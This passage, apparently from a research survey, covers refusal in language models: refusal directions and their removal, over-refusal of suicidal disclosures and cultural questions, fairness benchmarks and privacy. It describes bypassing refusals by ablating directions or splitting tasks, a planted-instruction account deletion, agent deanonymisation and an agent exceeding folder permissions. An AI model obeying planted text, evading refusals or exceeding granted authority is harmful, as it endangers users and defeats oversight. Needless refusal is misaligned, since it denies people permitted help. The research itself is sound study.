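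One of the researchers checked 50 disagreements by hand and agreed with the Llama judge in 47 cases and the Qwen judge in 41. These counts should total no more than 50, since the researcher's label can match only one of two conflicting labels. They make sense if the check treated refusal and safe compliance as the same "safe" outcome, but then many of the 50 cases were not disagreements about harm. Both judges were also among the models in the audit. The over-refusal figures are therefore much more reliable than the harmful compliance figures, and the correlation of −0.032 depends on both.

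### What happens inside the model

Researchers have looked for refusal in a model's activations. At each layer, the activations for a token form a list of numbers, or a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. If the average points for harmful and harmless requests lie some distance apart, the arrow from one to the other gives a direction. The cosine of the angle between two directions measures their similarity, and is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are at right angles.

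Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) reported in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that one such direction governed refusal in each of 13 chat models. They also reported that adding it to the activations made a model decline to list the health benefits of yoga. Later researchers have questioned both what this direction represents and whether there is only one.

#### Harmfulness and refusal

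Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that harmfulness has its own direction in a model's activations, distinct from the refusal direction. Chat software adds a few marker tokens between the user's request and the model's answer. The activations group by whether the request is harmful at the last token of the request, and by whether the model will refuse at the last marker token. A model can therefore decline a request that its activations have just marked as harmless, which may be what happens with the Python process.

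To test whether the harmfulness and refusal directions have different effects, Zhao and colleagues took harmless requests and added a question asking whether the prompt could cause harm. The model had to reply "Certainly" or "No". Shifting its activations along the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while shifting them along the refusal direction mostly left it at "No".

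A commenter on the post *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, which summarises the paper, objected that answering "No" is different from declining to answer. The researchers replied that the refusal direction might mainly produce words of refusal, and that it remains open whether models represent the idea of declining at all. This weakens the half of the experiment in which the model answered "No", because that answer could mean either that the model's assessment had not changed or that the shift favoured negative words. The change to "Certainly" is harder to explain away, and is good evidence that the harmfulness direction is about harm. *HARC* (2026) builds on the separation with a training method that couples the two directions.

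Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, asked which information a model uses to decide whether to refuse. In Olmo 3, a model family whose training stages are public, representations of moral content formed during pretraining. The refusal direction formed largely during post-training and had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 to its nearest counterpart in the base model. Reblitz-Richardson then exchanged parts of the activations between 42 pairs of matched requests. As the exchanges covered a wider range of moral content, their effect on the model's moral judgements grew, but their effect on refusal levelled off at what a single harm direction could produce.

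This model seems to refuse because of a fairly narrow signal of harm, even though it represents much more about right and wrong. The causal result comes from one model, and a smaller comparison suggests that Llama-3.1-8B draws on broader moral content when it refuses.

#### One direction or several

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 types of refusal, including hate speech, professional advice, questions with missing information and requests that treat the model as human. The cosines between directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, so the directions were related but clearly different. But adding any of them had much the same effect. At full strength, the hate-speech direction made Google's Gemma 2 refuse every prompt in the test, harmful or benign. The direction for requests that treat the model as human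 made it refuse all the harmful prompts and 97% of the benign ones.

The difference was in style. The second of these directions made the model stress that it was not human, while the one for incomplete requests led to short expressions of confusion. Joad and colleagues explain this by suggesting that all the types share a core set of features, with further features for particular styles and subjects.

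Other studies find more than one refusal direction. According to *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, one dominant direction governs refusal in Llama 3 8B, and smaller ones represent features such as role-play. *Minionese* (2026) summarises work by Wollschläger and colleagues, who found "concept cones", families of directions, each of which can produce refusal. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) reports that the refusal direction for Belarusian is close to the one for English, but those for Bashkir, Tajik and Yoruba differ substantially from it.

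The dispute is partly about what counts as one mechanism. Refusal counts as one if the test is whether a single adjustment can make a model refuse, since changing one direction is enough, but not if the model must represent all refusals alike.

The results from Joad and colleagues also help to interpret the audit. Pushing a single model harder towards refusal increases both justified and needless refusals, so there is a trade-off. But models can differ in how well they distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, which is how Qwen can beat Llama on both rates. To reduce both kinds of error, a developer has to improve this ability, because making the model more or less cautious overall won't reduce both.

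#### Harm and ignorance

Researchers disagree more sharply about whether a model uses the same direction when it declines for lack of knowledge as when it declines because of harm. Son and colleagues built 213 sets of four prompts. Each set had a harmful prompt, a closely matched harmless one, an unanswerable prompt, and a closely matched answerable one. In six models, the two refusal directions had a cosine of 0.70 to 0.79, an angle of roughly 40 degrees, at the layer where they were most alike.

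In *Two Refusals or One?*, Aaliyan found an average cosine of 0.049 across the layers of Llama-3.1-8B, which is close to a right angle, and a maximum of 0.183. Both studies also examined Gemma 2 9B, where Son and colleagues found 0.71 and Aaliyan found 0.12 at the layer with the strongest safety signal.

The difference persists within the same model, so the prompts are the most likely cause. Son and colleagues matched topic and wording across all four prompts, and kept only sets in which every model refused both prompts it was supposed to refuse. The matching removes differences in subject matter, but the filtering selects cases in which the model gives much the same response, so part of the similarity may come from the model preparing to write "sorry".

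Their other results suggest that refusals on grounds of harm and refusals from ignorance are partly separate. A classifier trained to recognise refusals on grounds of harm was 80% to 86% accurate on refusals from ignorance, but one trained on refusals from ignorance was only 58% to 63% accurate on refusals on grounds of harm, where guessing would give 50%. The grounds for refusing became distinct mainly in the last layers, where one direction favoured words such as "illegal" and "privacy". Son and colleagues suggest that the refusal is determined first and the reason for it later.

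### A person who discloses suicidal thoughts

A request for self-harm instructions may need a firm refusal, but someone who says they are thinking about suicide has usually not asked for anything dangerous. A model that declines to talk can leave them without a response when they need one.

In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) gave eight models more than 3,000 social media posts about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They counted a response as a refusal if it explicitly declined, replied generically without engaging with the person, or gave a referral or disclaimer instead of an answer. Microsoft's Phi-4-mini refused 21% to 28% of the time, depending on the dataset, and Llama-3.1-8B 10% to 19%. Most of the others rarely refused. A separate language-model judge checked every response for 29 possible problems, such as ignoring the person's distress or giving wrong information.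 On posts from a Reddit support forum, it found at least one problem in 18% to 64% of responses, depending on the model, so a response that engaged with the person was not necessarily safe.

The researchers then told the models which themes of suicidal thinking each Reddit post contained. Refusals by Llama-3.1-8B fell from 12.9% to 1.2%, but the share of responses with a problem rose from 55.5% to 71.8%. In a test on posts from X, labels for self-harm led Google's Gemma 3 to give inaccurate information far more often, including irrelevant support resources and inappropriate advice to escalate.

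Instructions from clinicians worked much better. The instructions were to acknowledge what the person had said, ask about immediate safety and help them reach suitable support. When models had both these instructions and the labels, problems on the Reddit posts fell to between 1.9% and 3.3%. A language model judged the responses against a rubric to produce these figures, and Goel and colleagues did not test whether the responses helped anyone.

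They also found that a refusal direction in the models' activations, built from ordinary harmful requests, none of them about suicide, predicted which disclosures Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.1-8B would refuse. This suggests that a general refusal mechanism is active where it may not belong, though it doesn't prove that the models treat a disclosure as a harmful request. How a model declines can matter as much as whether it declines. In one experiment, the researchers kept the clinicians' instructions in place and pushed Phi-4-mini's activations back towards refusal. Refusals on a selected set of Reddit posts rose from 1.7% to 10.5%, yet only 3.7% of responses had a problem, compared with 44.7% without the instructions. Nearly all of the responses still named the risk of suicide or self-harm.

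In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied refusals from the user's side. They surveyed 32 people who used chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, and interviewed 16 of the participants. On a scale from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful), the professionals rated a set of refusals 4.07 on average, and the users rated them 3.64. Both averages are close to neutral, even though the refusals came largely from complaints in the news and on Reddit.

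One user told a chatbot that alcohol made him more tired as he aged, and it replied that it could not give medical advice. He felt that it was no longer on his side. A professional warned that a depressed person might conclude that "even the AI doesn't want to help me". The professionals still generally supported referring users to human care, because they considered language models' output too unpredictable. One user was angry and sad when ChatGPT told him to seek help, but later thought it had done the right thing. He added that he was lucky to live ten minutes from a crisis centre.

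Users did not agree that gentler refusals were better. The study distinguishes hard refusals, which state plainly that the model cannot help, from soft ones, which redirect the conversation. One woman found hard refusals shaming but preferred them to soft ones, which she described as "camouflage", because she could tell what was happening.

### An agent with permission to act

An AI agent uses tools to act for someone, for example by sending messages or deleting files. Li and Zhao (2026) argue in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* that training agents to refuse is a category error. Harmful text does damage through its content, so withholding the text prevents the harm. But an action can be harmful because it goes beyond what the user allowed, even if the command looks ordinary.

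They write A for the authority the user granted and auth(a) for the authority an action a exercises. The action is within bounds if auth(a) ⊆ A, meaning it uses no permission outside the grant. Suppose a user asks an agent to tidy one folder, and it chooses a tool with access to the whole account. The agent completes the task and writes nothing offensive. It would get full marks on a test that records only whether the agent refused and whether the request was malicious. An agent that stayed inside the folder would get the same marks, so this kind of test can't distinguish the two.

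Refusing would not be right either, because the user wanted the folder tidied. Li and Zhao call refusal the extreme case in which the permitted scope is empty. They propose "least privilege", a principle from computer security under which a program gets only the permissions its task requires. Software outside the model would compare each action with the permissions the user granted, and allow it, narrow it or ask a person.

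They also cite evidence that training models to reject suspicious instructions can backfire. In one test, an agent retrieved a document containing a request to demonstrate account deletion by removing a particular user. The original model refused, but a version trained to resist planted instructions complied in 78% of such attacks, apparently because the request lacked the wording the model had learned to associate with danger.

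The argument is convincing about the scoring but less so about refusal. If refusal includes declining part of a request, an agent can refuse account-wide access and still tidy the folder. Li and Zhao would answer that the model cannot know where to stop because its input doesn't include the permissions the user granted. That is often true, but a developer can write those permissions into the system prompt. The model might still misread or ignore them, which is a good reason for an outside check but doesn't mean that no training could teach it where to stop. Li and Zhao's deletion example also concerns a defence against planted instructions, so it doesn't show that ordinary refusal training has the same effect.

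Some text is harmful only in certain circumstances, as the case of phone numbers shows. A model may lack the information needed to determine whether such text is harmful, which makes it difficult to decide when to refuse. The same problem arises with actions.

### The case for refusal

Refusal is still the right response to many requests, and Li and Zhao accept that it works when the text itself would be harmful. Declining is also easier for a model than answering well on a sensitive subject. The models that engaged more with suicidal users often gave them worse information, and only detailed guidance from clinicians made the answers reliably better by the study's measure.

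A plain refusal is also easy to recognise. The two judges in the audit almost always agreed on how often models refused harmless prompts, but agreed poorly on how often the models did harm. A developer can therefore compare refusal counts before and after a round of training with some confidence that a change is real. Users who know that a system has declined can also rephrase the question or look for help elsewhere.

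Because of this, measuring refusal reliably shows whether the model declined, but not whether it should have. That depends on the request and on facts the request may not include.

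## Fairness: bias in answers and unequal treatment in refusals

Fairness research examines whether a model portrays and serves people equally well across groups, such as those defined by sex, race, religion, caste or language. A model can treat people unfairly even if each of its refusals is right, because unfairness often lies in differences between answers. Refusal prevents only some of the kinds of failure this research covers.

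### Stereotypes, decisions and service

Stereotyped content links a group with a trait or a role. A single answer can show the problem, as with a joke about lazy immigrants, and refusing the request prevents the harm. Other stereotypes show only across many answers. A story about a female nurse is fine by itself, and only someone who reads a few hundred of the model's stories will notice that the nurses are never men.

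Unequal decisions about people can be detected only by comparing them. In the earlier hiring example, each recommendation looked reasonable by itself. The model could avoid this bias by refusing to make hiring recommendations, but then it would no longer provide the service.

Unequal service means that a model helps some people less than others, for example by refusing their harmless questions more often or answering them less well. In their audit, Al Hasan and Biswas observed one example, in which models refused harmless prompts about prominent religious groups. To detect unequal service, a tester has to ask several versions of the same question and compare the results.

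Refusals of harmful requests can be unequal too. Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, wrote 800 templates for demeaning requests and inserted 41 groups into each. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B refused requests targeting Mexicans more often than those targeting Americans, Canadians or French people. Among religious groups, they refused most often when the targets were Jews or Muslims and least often when they were Taoists. Each of these refusals was right, and the unfairness lies in the requests the models granted. More refusals would help here, provided they protect the groups for which the models refused less often.

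### The stereotype score

The stereotype score is the share of answered prompts in which the model makes the stereotypical choice:

stereotype score = stereotypical choices / answered prompts

If every prompt offers one stereotypical and one anti-stereotypical choice, a model with no preference scores 0.5. Refusals do not count as answers.

Suppose a model receives 100 prompts, refuses 20, and makes the stereotypical choice in 64 of its 80 answers. Its score is 64/80 = 0.8. After more safety training, it refuses 60 prompts and makes the stereotypical choice in 32 of the other 40. Users now see half as many stereotypes, but the score is still 32/40 = 0.8. The score correctly shows that the model is as biased as before when it answers, but it doesn't reflect the reduction in harmful output, so a developer also needs the number of stereotypical answers.

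StereoSet, the benchmark that introduced the score, reports it as a percentage, so 50 means no bias. A model that chose at random would also score 50, so StereoSet separately measures how often the model prefers a meaningful completion to a meaningless one, as Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026) explain in *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*.

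A nearly neutral average can also hide opposite biases. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports that leading reward models scored anti-stereotypical text higher for race and religion but stereotypical text higher for gender and profession, so the average was close to neutral. Results also differed between tests of the same bias. Of five models studied closely, the one with the least biased results on one dataset had the strongest gender stereotypes on another.

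BBQ, another common benchmark, uses questions about short scenes. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) describes BBQ's two settings. In the ambiguous setting, the scene does not contain the answer. If a man and a woman took a maths test and one of them failed, the right answer to "Who failed?" is "unknown". In the disambiguated setting, the scene contains the answer, and the model should use it even if it fits a stereotype. A model that always chose "unknown" would get every ambiguous question right and every disambiguated one wrong.

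### Explicit and implicit tests

Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured stereotype scores for seven models, including GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1, in *Redirected, Not Removed*, using about 45,000 prompts that covered nine types of bias and seven tasks. Explicit tasks openly require a choice between groups, such as which of two people from different castes should eat with the village elders. Implicit tasks are less direct. In one, the model fills the blank in "The ____ person was considered pure and sacred" from a list of castes.

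The researchers' main claim is that models counter stereotypes on explicit tasks but reproduce them on implicit ones, because safety training has taught them to recognise an open test of bias. Their own scores contradict the first half of this claim. Models made the stereotypical choice in 98.0% of their answers on decision-making, an explicit task, compared with 81.5% on sentence completion, an implicit one. Four of the seven models scored higher on the explicit tasks on average. The largest gap that the researchers highlight is also in this direction, with GPT-5.4-mini scoring 1.00 on decisions and 0.574 on completions.

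The refusal rates fit the claim better. GPT-5.4-mini refused 22.9% of the decision-making prompts but only 1.6% of the completion prompts. The score also leaves out replies that were off topic or merely repeated the prompt. Of 2,478 decision-making prompts, 1,227 produced an answer that counted, and all of those answers were stereotypical. If the model received each prompt once, about 50% of the decision-making prompts and 56% of the completion prompts produced a stereotype. The decision-making task therefore had a much higher score but a slightly lower rate of stereotyped output.

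The format of a task seems to matter more than how openly it tests for bias. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.910 on making decisions and 0.156 on judging which of two sentences was more plausible, though both tasks test for bias explicitly. On two implicit tasks, it scored 0.989 on filling in blanks and 0.149 on continuing a story.

The meaning of these scores also varies by task. The story task offers a stereotyped, a neutral and an irrelevant continuation, so a model that always chose the neutral one would score 0, and a score of 0.5 would not indicate a lack of bias. The fill-in-the-blank task asks for the "most contextually logical" group, and another task asks the model to assign roles according to "common societal perceptions". In these two tasks, a model could choose the stereotype because it knows that the prejudice exists, so a high score does not show that the model would discriminate.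 That knowledge is also useful to someone studying discrimination.

#### Negative and positive associations

There is better evidence that models refuse negative associations more often than positive ones. Kumar and colleagues used the fill-in-the-blank task to compare prompts containing negative descriptions, such as "polluted" or "criminal", with prompts containing positive ones, such as "pure" or "refined".

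| Type of bias | Refusals, negative description | Refusals, positive description | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geographic | 5.7% | 0.2% | about 28 |
| Gender | 3.7% | 0.3% | about 12 |
| Caste | 8.7% | 1.0% | about 9 |
| Race | 13.6% | 3.4% | 4 |
| Political party | 13.5% | 3.5% | about 4 |
| Social class | 1.3% | 0.5% | about 3 |
| Religion | 9.6% | 4.3% | about 2 |
| Health | 9.4% | 4.4% | about 2 |
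| Accent | 1.7% | 1.3% | about 1 |

The paper's summary of a four- to tenfold difference is roughly right for race, politics and caste but not for the other six types. The direction is still the same in every row, which makes sense if safety training concentrates on insults. A sentence calling Brahmins pure implies something about the castes that tradition ranks below them, but it contains nothing offensive that would trigger a refusal.

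Models refused only 8.7% of the caste prompts with negative descriptions. When they did answer, they nearly always chose the stereotypical group, so safety training does not reliably block these associations.

Kumar and colleagues attribute the pattern to safety training but did not test the same model before and after it. They all work at Enkrypt AI, which sells safety testing for AI systems and so stands to gain if customers believe that standard benchmarks miss problems. They have released their prompts and the models' outputs, so others can check the analysis.

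### Overt and covert bias

*Aligning to What?* (Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues, 2025) compares covert bias in models before and after training. Covert bias appears when a prompt suggests a person's race without naming it. The method adapts a sociolinguistics experiment in which people hear the same message in two accents and then describe the speakers.

They took tweets in African American English and versions of the same tweets in Standard American English. They put each into a frame such as "He says '...'. He is" and measured the probability of different next words, including personality traits and jobs. For a trait *t*, the association score is

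*q*(*t*) = average of log [ P(*t* | African American English) / P(*t* | Standard American English) ]

If "lazy" has a probability of 0.0012 after the first version of a tweet and 0.0010 after the second, that pair contributes log 1.2, or about 0.18. A model whose probabilities did not depend on dialect would score 0 for every trait. The test for overt bias uses the same frames, with words such as "Black" and "White" instead of dialect.

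The researchers then trained Llama 3 8B with three preference-based methods on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Training changed overt associations more easily than covert ones. Before and after training, the model linked both very unfavourable and very favourable traits with African American English, and neutral traits with Standard American English. When the tweets differed in meaning as well as dialect, almost every model tested linked African American English with less prestigious jobs. Longer training, other preference datasets and examples translated into African American English did not remove these patterns.

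This is good evidence that general safety data leaves covert bias largely in place, at least in models of this size. It is weaker evidence against preference training in general, because pairs of answers about bombs and insults don't directly target what a model infers from a speaker's grammar. A dataset that does might reduce the bias more.

### Unequal service across languages and countries

Testing service across languages is difficult because a model may answer badly in Thai simply because it learned less Thai. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, dealt with this by comparing each model with a copy that lacked its refusal direction. They gave both versions harmless prompts that look suspicious, in English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. A judge, GPT-5-mini, then chose the more helpful answer. The cost of safety training in language *L* is

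cost(*L*) = P(the judge prefers the copy | *L*)

and the disparity is cost(*L*) − cost(English).

The average cost across the five other languages was higher than in English by 19.3 percentage points for Gemma 3, 10.9 for Qwen 2.5 and 0.6 for Llama 3.3, but 10.3 points lower for Qwen3. The paper's claim that the cost is "consistently" higher for speakers of other languages therefore holds clearly for only two of the four models. When Yoon and colleagues compared only answers of similar length, the disparities for Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 fell to 13.3 and 8.0 points.

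They suggest that Qwen3's result arises because its safeguards often fail to engage outside English, so people using other languages get fuller answers but less protection. In their systematic review, *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English*, Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues (2026) also warn more generally that safety mechanisms may not carry over well to other languages.

Because deleting a refusal direction differs from omitting safety training, Yoon and colleagues checked their method by training two versions of a smaller Qwen3 base model, one with English safety data and one without. The measured burden of safety training was 57.9% in English and averaged 41.6% in the other languages, the same pattern as in the larger Qwen3. This supports their method of measurement, but the burden again fell more heavily on English speakers.

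Refusals accounted for most of the loss on the prompts closest to the boundary between safe and unsafe. On the other prompts, the two versions refused at similar rates, so counting only refusals would miss the loss there. The judge preferred the copy's answers to those prompts mainly because they were more usable and covered more of the question.

#### Questions about a country's values

*How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs* (Zahraei, Tur et al., 2026) examines 26 models' answers about public opinion in 16 countries of the Middle East and North Africa. It compares their answers to 864 survey questions with 1.53 million human responses. Models that had completed post-training refused 23.9% of questions on sensitive subjects, such as domestic violence and religious tolerance, and 12.4% of benign ones. Many of these refusals fail users with harmless requests, such as a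 student asking what Jordanians think about gender equality.

For each refusal, the researchers looked at the probabilities that the model had assigned to the possible survey answers. They measured accuracy as

1 − |model's answer − survey average| / length of the scale

If people average 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 4 and the model's answer is 2.5, its accuracy is 1 − 0.6/3 = 0.8. On sensitive questions, the answers that models had but refused to give averaged 0.718 in accuracy, compared with 0.690 for the answers they gave. Zahraei and colleagues call this withholding of fairly accurate answers the "alignment veto".

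The difference of 0.028 is small, is based on 29 questions that the researchers classified as sensitive, and did not replicate on a broader set of 222 questions. Stronger evidence suggests that refusal can hide an answer the model already has, because removing the refusal direction during generation led a model to produce the answer its probabilities had indicated.

Refusal explains only part of the problem, since only 11 of the 29 questions fit the veto pattern. On nine others, mostly about gender equality, models answered readily but inaccurately, so removing refusals would not help. Accuracy on sensitive questions also varied by country, from 0.53 for Algeria to 0.73 for Palestine, yet Palestine had the highest refusal rate, at 35.2%.

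### Methods for reducing unfairness

#### Counterfactual data augmentation

Counterfactual data augmentation changes the associations in training text. A developer lists pairs of words such as "his" and "her", finds sentences that contain them and swaps the words, so "The engineer finished his design" becomes "The engineer finished her design." One-sided augmentation trains the model only on the swapped sentences, while two-sided augmentation trains it on both versions. If both versions appear equally often, "engineer" no longer helps predict the pronoun, and training moves the model's probabilities for "his" and "her" closer together.

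Automatic swapping can also produce sentences such as "He was pregnant with twins", and training on unnatural text can make a model less fluent. To prevent this, Parihar and colleagues use a larger model to rewrite each swapped sentence with more context, then discard the sentences for which the target model's uncertainty about meaning is highest, for example the top 30%. They report less bias than with plain swapping and no loss of language ability. They tested only gender bias, in small models such as BERT, GPT-2 and a Llama model with one billion weights.

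#### Balanced preference data

In *BiasGRPO*, Reddy, Yang and Zhai (2026) assembled about 21,000 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, to teach models how to answer loaded questions, which swapping pronouns in training text does not do. They extended an existing dataset on race, gender and religion to 11 areas, including age, disability and social class.

They also built a reward model for bias. Because it is hard to score a sentence's bias directly, they showed language models four sentences at a time and asked which were the most and least biased. They converted these choices into scores between 0 and 1 and trained a small model to predict the scores. During the main training, Microsoft's Phi-2 wrote four answers to each prompt, and training favoured those that scored above the group's average. Even if all four were biased, the model could learn from the least biased one.

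Phi-2's accuracy on ambiguous BBQ questions rose from 27.5% to 31.2%, still below the 33.3% expected from guessing among three options. Its average toxicity score on BOLD fell by about half, from 0.029 to 0.014. Every training method that Reddy and colleagues tried on Llama 3.2 3B made the BBQ result worse, so the benefit may not carry over to other models.

Reward models can also treat the people who supply preferences unequally. If 70% of raters prefer one answer and 30% prefer another, a single reward model will mostly learn the majority's view. Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, kept groups with different preferences separate when learning rewards. In a controlled experiment, this reduced the accuracy gap between the best- and worst-served groups from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points.

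#### Fairness constraints on rewards

Another approach is to leave the preference data alone and restrict what the reward model may learn from it. Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, do this as follows:

1. They label each preference pair with a group, such as the sex of the user or of the person the prompt is about.
2. For each pair, they calculate the probability that the reward model ranks the preferred answer higher.
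3. They average these probabilities within each group and compare the averages.
4. They add a penalty to the training objective if the difference exceeds a set tolerance.
5. They increase the weight of the penalty for as long as the difference remains too large.

If the averages are 0.80 for men and 0.70 for women, the gap is 0.10, which exceeds a tolerance of 0.05 by 0.05. With a weight of 10, the penalty is 0.5, and training has to balance this penalty against the accuracy of the rankings.

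For Gemma 2 2B, this reduced the bias score on ambiguous BBQ questions from 14.73 to 6.81, while accuracy barely changed. The 14.73 is a previously published score, so the comparison is less exact. With the same constraint, the bias score fell from 11.91 to 9.15 for Phi-3-Mini and from 11.44 to 9.11 for Qwen 2.5 1.5B.

BBQ tests stereotypes more directly than it tests decisions. *Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models* (2025) covers tasks closer to the hiring case, including predicting whether someone will reoffend and classifying people's occupations from their biographies. Compared with a majority vote over 32 attempts, applying a single fairness reward model to the reasoning of Llama 3.2 3B reduced gaps between groups without reducing accuracy.

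#### Prompts and other changes at run time

A developer can also change the request. Zahraei and colleagues found that models refused fewer sensitive questions and answered more accurately when asked how an average person from a country would respond than when asked to imagine being that person. But the answers also became less varied, so they matched a country's average opinion better and its range of opinion worse. Asking in Arabic, Persian or Turkish instead of English reduced accuracy by 0.05 on average.

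Retrieval could add relevant survey results to the model's input, which a change of wording cannot do. These results would give the model better evidence for the gender-equality questions that it now answers inaccurately. The model could still fail to use them, and a one-sided selection of documents would introduce a new bias.

*Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) describes a more direct method. The method finds words in the prompt that identify a group, creates versions with other groups, and calculates the next-word probabilities for each. It then adjusts the original probabilities to make them equal across the versions. In the hiring case, a man's application and an otherwise identical one from a woman would lead to the same probability of "yes". The method depends on finding every relevant word, and an applicant's dialect or school could still reveal the group.

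### When definitions of fairness conflict

All of these methods need a definition of equal treatment, and some common definitions are incompatible. Demographic parity requires a model to recommend the same share of each group. Equalised odds requires it to recommend the same share of qualified people in each group, and likewise for unqualified people.

Suppose 60 of 100 male applicants and 40 of 100 female applicants are qualified. A model that makes no mistakes recommends 60 men and 40 women. This satisfies equalised odds but violates demographic parity by 20 percentage points. To recommend 50 from each group, the model would have to reject ten qualified men and recommend ten unqualified women. It would then recommend 83% of qualified men and 100% of qualified women, which violates equalised odds.

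Choi and colleagues accept that perfect fairness is often impossible in practice, and their results show that a fairness constraint may improve only the measure it targets. On employment data, training for demographic parity reduced the gap on that measure from 0.037 to 0.007 but left the gap in equalised odds almost unchanged, at 0.111 compared with 0.112. The equalised-odds figures varied greatly between runs, so small differences between them mean little.

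A model can also be wrong when it gives the same answer for every group. *DART* (2026) describes "false equality", in which a model denies legitimate differences between groups. If a disease is more common in one population, a doctor needs the model to report the difference. Training that rewards identical answers could make the model less accurate, and counting refusals would not detect the error.

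These conflicts do not excuse every disparity. In the original hiring example, the applications were identical, so both definitions require equal recommendation rates for men and women. No plausible definition justifies refusing a harmless question in Korean and answering it in English. Cases are difficult when groups differ in something relevant to the answer, or when the measure of that difference is biased. If past discrimination kept qualified women from gaining the experience that an employer counts, the figure of 40 is too low. A model can then satisfy equalised odds on the recorded data while continuing the discrimination.

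## Privacy: declining to disclose information and not holding it

Unfair treatment shows in a model's answers, even if someone has to compare hundreds of them to see it. A privacy problem may not show in any answer, because a model can hold personal data in its weights without disclosing it. People use the word "privacy" for three different concerns about language models:

- A model may reproduce personal data that it memorised in training.
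- A model may pass on something that a user told it in confidence.
- A model may help someone find or infer facts about another person.

Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, also count as privacy risks leaks of stored conversations through a security breach or a company's own data policy, which don't depend on the model's behaviour. Refusal training directly addresses requests for facts about other people and gives some protection to information shared in confidence. It can make a model less likely to reveal memorised data, but the data stay in the weights.

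### Finding facts about another person

A model that recognises and refuses a request for a stranger's address withholds the address whether it would have come from the model's weights or from a web search. Some requests are harder to recognise because no single fact in them is private. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, collected the profiles of 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn pages. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers, then asked an AI agent with web search to identify each person. It named 226 correctly and 25 wrongly, for $1 to $4 per profile. The agent would probably identify a smaller share of people who try to stay anonymous, because users who link to LinkedIn are not hiding who they are.

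The agent also identified 9 of 33 scientists from interview transcripts that Anthropic had partly redacted, though the researchers had to judge these matches by hand. It refused or gave no name in 22 cases. Refusal therefore offers some protection, but a model has little reason to decline a task that looks harmless on its own. Lermen and colleagues note that an earlier attack on the same transcripts avoided refusals by splitting the work into such tasks.

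### Passing on a confidence

Suppose an employee tells an assistant about a diagnosis in order to fill in a medical leave form, and later asks it to email colleagues about covering some shifts. The diagnosis belongs in the form but not in the email. Refusing to write the email would be unhelpful, so the assistant should write it and leave the diagnosis out.

Contextual integrity, a theory of privacy, explains the difference. As *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) describes it, whether a flow of information is appropriate depends on the type of information, its subject, the sender, the recipient and the terms on which it is shared. Here the information and its subject stay the same, but the recipient changes. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) observes that people protect secrets by judging what to share with whom, not by forgetting them.

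Models have often misjudged when to disclose private information. Mireshghallah and Li cite a 2023 test in which GPT-4 revealed it inappropriately 39% of the time and ChatGPT 57%. Both models are old, but *Privacy Conductor* (2026) reports that larger models and deeper reasoning did not solve the problem in a more recent benchmark of workplace agents.

Training models to make these judgements helps. In *MemPrivacy* (2026), a specialised model with only 0.6 billion weights made better privacy decisions than the strongest general-purpose model in the comparison. Language models judged the results on the developers' own benchmark, so the size of the advantage elsewhere is uncertain. Training also lacks a universal standard to aim for. *Capable but Careless* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer, warns that its labels for appropriate disclosure may vary across cultures, organisations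 and users.

Counting refusals would be a poor way to measure a model's ability to judge what to disclose. *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* (2026) describes simulations in which models were asked to play characters who hold personal information. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to take part because it took the exercise for an attempt to obtain personal data. The researchers recorded this separately, since declining a simulation is different from deciding within a conversation whether to share something. In another simulation, a character told an employee that she was married when it would have been enough to say that she had given this information to the benefits desk.

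*Privacy Conductor* recommends limiting what reaches the model. Software that drafts an email can't disclose a diagnosis it never received. The same reasoning applies to training data, which can also include information shared in confidence. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the company may train on individuals' ChatGPT conversations, subject to their settings and opt-outs.

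### What a model has memorised

*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes memorisation from extraction. A model has memorised a training passage if training on that passage caused the model to give it an unusually high probability. Extraction means getting the model to reproduce the passage.

A model that reproduces a training passage has not necessarily memorised it, because some text is easy to guess. To account for this, Cooper and colleagues compare training passages with similar passages that the model never saw. Given the start of a Wikipedia passage, OLMo 2 32B reproduced the next ten tokens for about 7.5% of training passages and about 1.8% of unseen ones, so roughly a quarter of the apparent extractions could be ordinary prediction. A model may also have memorised passages that it fails to reproduce.

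In *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026) asked three chat models for the email addresses of 200 people in a public collection of messages from the energy company Enron. They excluded addresses that follow an obvious pattern, such as first name and surname, and added 100 invented people to detect guessing. They then trained the models by reinforcement learning on 1,052 factual questions that contained no email addresses, and asked for the addresses again.

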